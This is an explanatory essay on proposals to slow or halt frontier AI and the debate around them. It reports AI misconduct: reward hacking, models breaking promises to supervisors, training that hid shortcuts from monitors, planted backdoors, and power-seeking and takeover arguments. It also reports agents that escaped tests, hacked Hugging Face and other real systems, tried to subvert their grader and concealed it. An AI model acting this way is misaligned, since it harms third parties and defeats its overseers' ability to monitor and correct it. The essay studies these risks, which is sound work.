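# Existential and Cultural Risks from Advanced AI: The Case for Slowing or Halting Development, and Its Critics

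## Who wants to slow or halt frontier AI, and what they fear

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which today come from a handful of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some researchers and organizations want these companies to slow down or stop. They fear that AI systems will become far more capable than people, that nobody will be able to control them, and that humanity could then lose the power to decide its future or die out. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has worked on the problem since 2005. Since September 2026, some heads of AI companies have also called for a slower pace, but not a halt.

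### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* would be an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. One example would be a system that outdid the best physicists, lawyers, programmers and generals, each at their own work. A program that beats every human at the board game Go but can do nothing else does not qualify. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, requires it to do so at all of them. A system could meet the first definition and still fail at things most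 people do easily, which would matter to anyone drafting a law.

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a developer tells a coding system to make a program pass its tests, meaning that it should repair the program. If the system instead rewrites the tests so that they always pass, it is *misaligned*. Researchers call this cheating reward hacking, and Scher and colleagues list it among the faults that developers have tried and failed to train out of current models.

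*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. For example, if an AI copied itself onto thousands of machines without its developers' knowledge, switching off the original would not stop the copies. In the nearest real case, which was much smaller, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and in many cases tried to hide it (Gioino 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and they also tried to break into the program that graded their work. As far as anyone knows, the attack did no lasting harm, but Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults.

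An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. It would be one if people lived on but permanently lost control of every important decision to machines. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted terrorism, war or mass surveillance, and they reserve their strongest measures for AI that could permanently disempower people.

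### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The public campaign began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Their reasons included propaganda, the automation of jobs and loss of control, and they wanted outside audits before laboratories trained large models. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but no laboratory paused.

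Some critics thought the letter asked for too much, or for the wrong thing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, thought it asked for far too little. His *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, without exceptions, arguing that humanity would not survive a failed first attempt and so could not learn from it. Two months after the letter, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

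Amodei objected to the 2023 proposal, though he later came to support a version of it. He doubts that the extra time would have been useful because, in his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and could hardly deceive anyone. Studying their alignment, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second demand, the Statement on Superintelligence (its own announcement now carries the date 27 March 2026). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which governments should not lift until two conditions hold:

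1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did people who agree on little else, such as the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The demand is narrower than that of 2023 because it leaves ordinary AI products alone, but it is much more open-ended because it has no fixed term like the six months proposed then. The signatories did not settle who would certify a scientific consensus or how to measure public buy-in, so the prohibition could last a few years or for ever. Russell played down the proposal's severity; Hardin quotes him as calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely a requirement of adequate safety measures.

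In 2026 the demand to slow or halt frontier AI spread to parliaments and companies, largely because AI systems had changed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI first escaped in May and attacked other companies in July. Also in July, employees of frontier companies began signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which requested tools for slowing automated AI research and eventually had 1,386 employee signatures. In September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another in the US Congress. No country has yet passed such a law. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the two scientists backed an open letter for such a regulator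 in October.

### Who asks for what

These proposals use four terms that people often confuse. A *slowdown* is a slower pace of development, a *pause* is a stop for a set time, a *halt* is a stop until certain conditions are met, and a *ban* is a legal prohibition. By these definitions, the October 2025 signatories want a halt imposed by law.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who is now MIRI's president, hold the most uncompromising position. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence made with today's methods would almost certainly end human life. They want governments to ban frontier development everywhere by treaty. They write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, that the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons offer some precedent for checking compliance. Yudkowsky told the New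 York Times that anything less than an effective treaty would be a "sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*. Gioino reports that Soares does not regard the disaster as inevitable and wants nations to treat a rogue superintelligence "at least on par with nuclear weapons".

MIRI's policy staff write in a cooler tone. Scher and colleagues propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last decades, and they admit that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the plan calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of building superhuman AI with present methods, a weaker claim than the book's title makes.

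David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, founded the nonprofit Evitable in 2025 to campaign for an "immediate indefinite international moratorium" on AI development. In October 2026 he and several co-authors published a study of how to enforce a pause through hardware. They propose stopping production of chips that can train new models and replacing them with chips that can only run existing ones.

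In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, Bengio asked that companies show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to release. A company that could not do so would have to wait until it could. He also wants licences and compulsory liability insurance, as in aviation or nuclear energy.

Two weeks later, Bengio (2026) went further and addressed the companies' staff directly in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the main goal of releasing the next model. He does not expect sufficient regulation in time, and he rejects each company's claim that it must arrive first because only it can be trusted. He concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information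 and resources that outsiders lack. He also has a stake in whether they leave, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells his readers that it needs people like them. It is unclear whether departures help. Soares had advised Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, to consider organising his coworkers instead, though Soares later said he was glad that Coxon had ignored the advice.

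The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause first and a treaty afterwards. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing.

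Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has explained his position at greater length than any other company leader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. But he wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on the subject. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but distrusts Amodei, since Anthropic was winning that race when he proposed slowing it.

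| Who | What they ask for | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A worldwide ban on frontier development, with monitoring and enforcement | Indefinitely; Scher and colleagues at MIRI would wait until development is safe, potentially for decades |
| Krueger | An immediate international moratorium | Indefinitely |
| Bengio | No training or release without proof of safety; licences and insurance | Until the developer of each system has proved it safe |
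| AI Futures Project | A pause in AI research and development now, then a negotiated international slowdown | Until people know with high confidence how to build such systems safely |
| Amodei and some other company leaders | A slower pace, with no general pause | No fixed end |

Much of the disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project is about how long the safety research will take. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks the work needs many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a unilateral American pause would provide around six months. Anyone who thinks the research needs a decade must therefore favor an agreement with China.

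### The argument in outline

Most of these people make the same basic argument, although they differ in how sure they are of each step. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives MIRI's version. The general form is as follows.

1. **Developers can build a superintelligence.** Nothing suggests that progress must stop at the human level. Bensinger and colleagues point to Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. (Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example shows that human skill is no ceiling, but not that other fields will go as fast.)
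2. **It may have goals nobody chose.** Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts up to trillions of numbers, and nobody can read the model's goals off those numbers or set them by hand.
3. **It could take control.** A system that was better than people at science, hacking, persuasion and strategy would probably win a conflict with them. Soares compares this to a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen: he is sure who will win and much less sure which piece will give checkmate.
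4. **There may be no second try.** Engineers usually learn from accidents. Here the hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.
5. **So developers should slow down or stop** until they know how to avoid this.

The catastrophe would occur only if all of the first four links hold. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent. Advocates of a halt reply that a lower probability would be enough to justify one, and Scher and colleagues call even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. The last link also depends on whether governments can enforce a slowdown and whether researchers would use the time well.

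Critics dispute different steps in the argument. Those who see AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, doubt that intelligence turns so easily into power over the world. Others expect training to produce systems that mostly do as they are told, or expect early failures to be small enough to learn from. Some, like Amodei, accept that the danger is serious but reject a general pause. Others focus less on any single step than on who profits from talk of extinction.

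Krueger and others warn of a separate danger, *gradual disempowerment*, in which people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture because AI does one job after another better or more cheaply. Employers might replace their staff, ministries might hand decisions to software, and a government that no longer depended on its citizens' work or taxes would have less reason to listen to them. This could happen even if AI systems had no hidden goals and did exactly what their owners asked.

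## Why training may produce goals nobody chose

People who want to halt frontier AI fear that training will leave a model with goals that nobody chose and that nobody will notice in time. They do not expect an engineer to program a model to seek human extinction. In this debate, a goal need not involve feeling. A chess program "wants" to win only in the sense that it finds moves that lead to a win, and finds others when its opponent blocks its first plan.

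### How developers train a model

A language model begins as a network of numbers, called parameters, set at random. Developers first have it predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. After each guess, software calculates whether a higher or lower value for each parameter would have made the correct word more likely, and shifts the parameter slightly in that direction. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it follows instructions badly.

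Next comes reinforcement learning, which works in a loop:

1. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, usually many times over.
2. A grader scores each attempt. It may be a program that checks whether the repaired code passes its tests, or a second model that imitates human judgements.
3. Software adjusts the parameters so that whatever the model did in its high-scoring attempts becomes more likely, and whatever it did in the low-scoring ones becomes less likely.
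4. The loop starts again with new tasks.

Each round replaces the parameters, θ, with θ + η∇J(θ), where J(θ) is the average score. The gradient ∇J(θ) points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and η is a small number that keeps the step short.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the version that uses human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements and then does the grading. This method relies on the raters recognising good answers and on the reward model representing their preferences faithfully.

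Developers choose the tasks, the grader and the example texts, and these choices strongly shape the model. But no step in training checks why the model does well. If the model acts for a bad reason and still gets full marks, training strengthens that reason.

### Two motives, one score

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent in a simple video game for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent could have learned either to seek the coin or just to run right. Both would earn the same score on every level, so training on that score could not favor one over the other. The agent learned to run right, so if the coin is put somewhere else, it runs past the coin to the end of the level, whereas an agent that had learned to seek the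 coin would go and find it.

The score was fine in this case, since the researchers wanted the coin and rewarded the coin, but a different motive happened to lead to the same reward. A badly chosen score is a separate problem. If raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, a model that learns to sound confident has learned what they rewarded. The same is true of the coding system that rewrites its tests. Developers can fix a bad score by measuring something closer to what they want. In the coin game, they can keep the score and move the coin around during training.

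Neither remedy clearly works on what researchers call a *reward-seeking* model, which tries to work out what the grader will approve of and then does it. If the developers move the coin, the model still fetches it because that earns the point, and if they improve the score, it does whatever the improved score rewards. Wherever a competent grader is watching, it behaves just like a model that has the goals its developers intended, so its good scores are weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

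### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares think that present methods will almost certainly give a superintelligence the wrong goals. Broken into separate claims, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers grow a model by adjusting its parameters and do not understand what they have grown.
2. Training on hard tasks produces systems that act as if they want things, because persistence pays.
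3. What a system wants will have some connection to what its developers rewarded, but a loose one that nobody can predict.
4. A more capable system has more ways to get what it wants, and the best of them may look nothing like its behaviour in training.
5. Very few of the things it might want are best served by a world full of thriving people.

For the second claim, they cite o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In one hacking test, the server that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the test system and used it to start the server and make it output the answer.

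An analogy with evolution supports the third and fourth claims. Natural selection in effect scored our ancestors only on how many descendants they left. Those who liked sweet and fatty food took in more energy and left more descendants, so the taste spread. People ended up wanting the taste itself. Once they could make their own food, they made ice cream, and later sucralose, which tastes like sugar but provides almost no energy. They also invented contraception. Someone who knew only the rule of selection would hardly have predicted sucralose, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI developers are in the same position.

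Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, used the book to stress-test a method from safety engineering. People using the method set out a case as explicit claims, arguments and evidence, and check whether each simplification is true enough for the decision at hand. When uncertainty is very high, they conclude, support may have to come from theoretical arguments instead of measurements on the system, but those arguments must also be grounded in fact. The book's argument is such a case. Researchers can check the first two claims, and part of the third, on existing models. The last two are about systems nobody has built, so it matters a lot whether the evolution analogy is true enough.

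Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the analogy between evolution and AI training compares the wrong things. He argued in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that evolution selected genomes, and a genome only sets up a brain that then learns for decades on its own. AI training repeatedly adjusts a model's connections in response to what the model has just done, which evolution never did to anyone's brain, so training is more like an upbringing than like the history of a species. Developers can also stop, look at the result and train again.

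Defenders of the analogy can answer that the third claim needs only a clear case in which strong selection for one thing produced a creature that wanted something else. The coin agent is a second such case, and it was trained in the kind of way that AI developers use. This is a good defence of the possibility, but it does not establish how often the mismatch occurs or that it must be fatal. One species is thin evidence on either point, and even in ours most people still love their children.

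### Counting arguments

Some researchers have tried to show that unintended goals are probable, not just possible, by counting the motives that could earn a model a high score in training. Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known version of this argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to behave well in training, so that its developers don't change the goal. (This is a case of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims.) Only a few possible motives are the ones the developers intended. If far more motives would lead a model to earn a high score by pretending than by being honest, training will probably produce a model that pretends. Carlsmith was less sure than this and put the probability of such scheming at about 25 percent.

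Pope and Nora Belrose replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. A task with ten yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer has 1,024 possible cases. A network that has learned the right answers to 1,000 of them could still answer the other 24 in 2^24, or nearly 17 million, different ways, only one of which is entirely correct. If training were equally likely to produce any of these solutions, the network would do no better than chance on new cases, but real networks often do very well on them. Training must therefore heavily favour some solutions over others, so the number of bad solutions is weak evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

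Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He would count the algorithms that a network might carry out and give more weight to simple ones, since training tends to find those. This change rescues the argument but makes it depend on which motives are simple. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a simple goal and needs no roundabout reasoning about means. Several related motives share these advantages, but a wish to do what the user asked might be simple too. Belrose and Pope seem to be right about bare counting, and experiments are needed to find out what training favours.

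In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Belrose and Pope also argue that developers have more control over AI than parents and governments have over people. Parents and governments can't rewire anyone's brain, but developers can read and change every parameter of a model, run it through the same situation thousands of times, and train against whatever they dislike. Dung and Mai cite an experiment that should temper this confidence. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Standard methods, including human feedback and training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, failed to remove the fault. Because the researchers planted the fault themselves, the experiment does not show how often such faults arise by accident. But it suggests that developers can have access to every parameter and still not know which ones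 to change.

### Experiments on reward-seeking and hidden shortcuts

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research asked whether reinforcement learning makes a model more reward-seeking. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

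Telling a model what its grader likes is an unreliable test. It sometimes works. When a user asked a copy from late in training for an odd number, and stray data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewards even ones, the model answered 4. But capable models often recognise the set-up and give the answer they think the testers want. So the researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For one copy, these documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and for another they described the reverse.

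Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its coding task. The two beliefs made a modest difference early in training and an enormous one later.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise differ by a factor of about 2 between the two early copies and about 68 between the two late copies. Without any invented documents, the late model already broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time, but it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

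A more mundane experiment used questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the strength of the trend varied. The balance changed little when the documents instead described conflicts between users and leadership, or between either of them and an invented EU law, so the model had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The researchers also checked their method on models whose motives they knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests followed the grader much more than the original did, with a gap between the two beliefs of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

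The result may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test during a training course on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Nobody yet knows why the two models differ. And o3 is old by now, though newer models give some cause for the same suspicion. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, and that the evaluator METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. (Knowing about a grader is of course a good deal less than working for it.)

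Google found by accident that a penalty can hide a problem. In a small training run that was not part of any product, it mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Over the run, words about hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as a reason for not penalising what Google's models write in their reasoning.

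In a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The model need not have intended to hide anything, since training removed the words that lowered its score. But a developer who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse.

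Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits, such as reward-seeking, spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a single task. A trick that works only on this task can be rewarded up to 10,000 times, and so can a habit of guessing what the grader wants. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task-specific trick can be rewarded at most 100 times, while the general habit can still be rewarded up to 10,000 times. *Physics of RL* reports a similar result in a toy model, where reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still become dominant if the training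 is varied enough.

This is awkward because varied training is also the usual fix for the coin problem. But the argument applies to any habit that works everywhere, and honestly trying to do what the user wants works nearly everywhere too. The two habits earn different scores only where the grader makes mistakes, so varied training may be much less risky for developers whose graders are accurate.

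### From present models to superintelligence

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object, in *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* (2025), that the book's theory fits whatever present models do. They argue that its proponents take misbehavior as a warning and good behavior as a sign that the model is pretending or is too weak for its real goals to show. They want a theory of AI goals to make predictions that could prove false before the catastrophe, and they find mostly parables and analogies in the book. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI systems meant to automate work, so a halt would hurt their business, but their objection still deserves an answer.

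The book answers that the decisive test would be a real superintelligence, and that humanity would not survive a failure. If so, it is unreasonable to demand the test first. That explains why the evidence is missing but doesn't supply any. But some of the theory is testable. The o3 study found a trend when it could have found none, as the attempt with Olmo did, and the claim that training can produce motives nobody chose now has real but mixed support. The much stronger claim, that present methods would almost certainly give a superintelligence lethal motives, makes no prediction about o3 that a milder view doesn't also make, so Barnett and colleagues have a point about that claim.

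None of the 2026 studies found a model with a lasting plan of its own. Breaking a promise in order to finish a coding task is very different from wanting to run the world, and the o3 copies had not gone through the safety training meant to correct such behaviour. Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a median human would want, but he remains very worried about later systems.

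The o3 results are one concrete reason for this worry. A reward-seeker behaves well as long as a competent grader is watching, and people can still check much of what present models do. They could check less of what a superintelligence did, although some work, such as a computer-verified proof, is easy to check however hard it was to find. Højmark and colleagues add that, in the extreme case, a reward-seeker might try to seize the grading process. Safety tests before release might not reveal the danger, since a reward-seeker would try to pass those too, so Højmark and colleagues want developers to look for reward-seeking during training.

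## How a misaligned AI could take control and cause extinction

A model with a goal nobody chose isn't necessarily dangerous. The goal may be trivial, like running to the right-hand end of a video game level, and the model may be too weak to do serious harm in pursuing it. People who fear an AI takeover have to explain why a system with a harmless-looking goal would seek power over people, and how it could gain enough power to take control.

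People who warn of an AI takeover have to say whether they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never again overrule the AI. An AI could disempower people without killing anywhere near all of them, and some of the best objections to the claim that AI could cause extinction hardly apply to disempowerment.

### Why different goals may lead to the same means

The usual account of why an AI would seek control goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In one of his examples, a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off, and it would try to get more computing power to improve its play.

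In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general thesis called *instrumental convergence*. He holds that certain intermediate aims help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. There would be fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it or changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to seek greater intelligence, better technology and more steel, since each would lead to more paperclips. Bostrom also defends the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, a superintelligence would not give up on making paperclips just because the goal is trivial.

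Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks people with such fears confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that humans seek dominance because they descend from social primates that benefited from it. Machines have no such ancestry, they argued, so they will have no drive to dominate unless someone gives them one.

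LeCun's objection is a good answer to anyone who imagines a resentful robot, but Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments don't require a drive to dominate. As Stuart Russell points out, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so the task itself gives it a reason to stay on. LeCun's objection still raises a fair question about how far an AI would go to protect itself, since people who want coffee also want to stay alive, and very few of them try to seize power to make sure they do.

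### What the power-seeking theorem proves

For more than a decade the thesis rested mainly on examples like these. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, presented at a conference in 2021. They wanted to know whether power-seeking follows from having goals at all, or whether people just read human motives into machines.

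They model the world as a set of states with possible moves between them. A reward function, which stands for a goal, gives each state a number. An *optimal* agent always makes the moves that earn it the highest total over time, and each step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Power, by their definition, is the ability to achieve many different goals, so they take an average over goals:

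POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and R is a reward function drawn at random. V\* is the highest total reward the agent could get from s under that reward function, and E is the average over draws. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward for its current state whatever it does next. The fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

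A small decision tree shows how this works.

```
Start
├── Switch off ──── Off (for ever)
└── Stay on
    ├── Outcome A (for ever)
    ├── Outcome B (for ever)
    └── Outcome C (for ever)
```

Suppose each of the four final outcomes has a random value between 0 and 1. An agent that has switched off can reach only one outcome, which is worth 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that has stayed on can choose the best of the other three, which is worth 3/4 on average. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so for a patient agent, which cares only about where it ends up, staying on is the right choice for three goals out of four.

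The theorem does not depend on drawing the values this way. An agent whose goal favours shutdown might assign values of 3 to Off, 2 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C. These values can be shuffled among the four outcomes in 24 ways. Off gets the 3 in only 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for every reward function in a broad class of environments. If one branch offers at least as many options as another, in a precise sense, then at least half of the shuffled versions of any goal favour that branch.

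They apply this to the video game Pac-Man. When the player dies, the game stops forever on one final screen, but a living player can still reach thousands of different situations. Staying alive is therefore best in the long run for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In one small example, they showed that at least three quarters of goals favour avoiding shutdown, up from at least half. They also suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

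This answers part of LeCun's objection, because the proof doesn't assume a human-like motive. The agent has a reason to avoid shutdown because shutdown leaves it with only one option, which is to stay off.

### What the theorem leaves open

Shuffling treats every version of a goal as equally likely, but developers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the share of shuffles that favour crime, but it would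 hardly make him more likely to commit a crime. Belrose and Pope made much the same objection to counting arguments about training, and it applies at least as well here.

Thorstad has another objection, which he calls the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave. This network contains more options than the rest of the tree, so by the same theorem, going there would be the best choice for most goals. Either developers have found a very easy way to make AI safe, or a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and would not care how many there are. The second seems likely, in which case the number of options in a model is a poor guide to what an agent would do, because it depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

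Turner has become one of the harshest critics of his own theorem. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the post that presented the early results, calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He stands by the mathematics but thinks it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does. The theorem's agent calculates how to get the most reward, but a model that earned high rewards in training may not pursue reward at all. A reward-seeking model, like the kind Højmark and colleagues looked for in o3, would be closer to the theorem's agent. Turner's later paper with Tadepalli no longer requires agents to be optimal, and he considers it more realistic, but it still counts possible settings of an agent and does not study how training selects one.

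Even an agent that seeks power may not seek much of it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help an agent achieve most goals.
2. Most intelligent agents will pursue some power.
3. Most intelligent agents will pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control permanently.

Thorstad accepts something like the first claim in the case of money, which would help him with many of his goals. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He is right that a takeover requires the third claim to be true and that the theorem does not prove it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking power disempowers others.

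The thesis may predict more about agents that are already powerful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in it but notes that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, whether a judge or a billionaire is better placed depends on what they want to do. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because that much power helps with almost any goal. The argument is therefore strongest for a superintelligence and much weaker for the systems researchers can test.

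Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* adds that the usual argument applies only if an AI cares about outcomes in the world, not only about how it behaves, and expects a takeover attempt to serve its goals better than cooperating would. If an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 60, it should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 60 percent. Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments tend to assume that a takeover would be easy, in which case even a slight preference for takeover over cooperation could be enough to motivate an attempt. A weak system has good reason to cooperate whatever its goals, because its attempt would probably fail, but this reason loses force as the system becomes more capable.

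### The incidents of summer 2026

Thorstad expects capable language models to avoid the cruder mistakes because they understand human morality. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. But a model can answer an ethical question correctly and still act against that answer when a task gets hard.

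In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent reasoned that its attack was "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead to get the solution to its task. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

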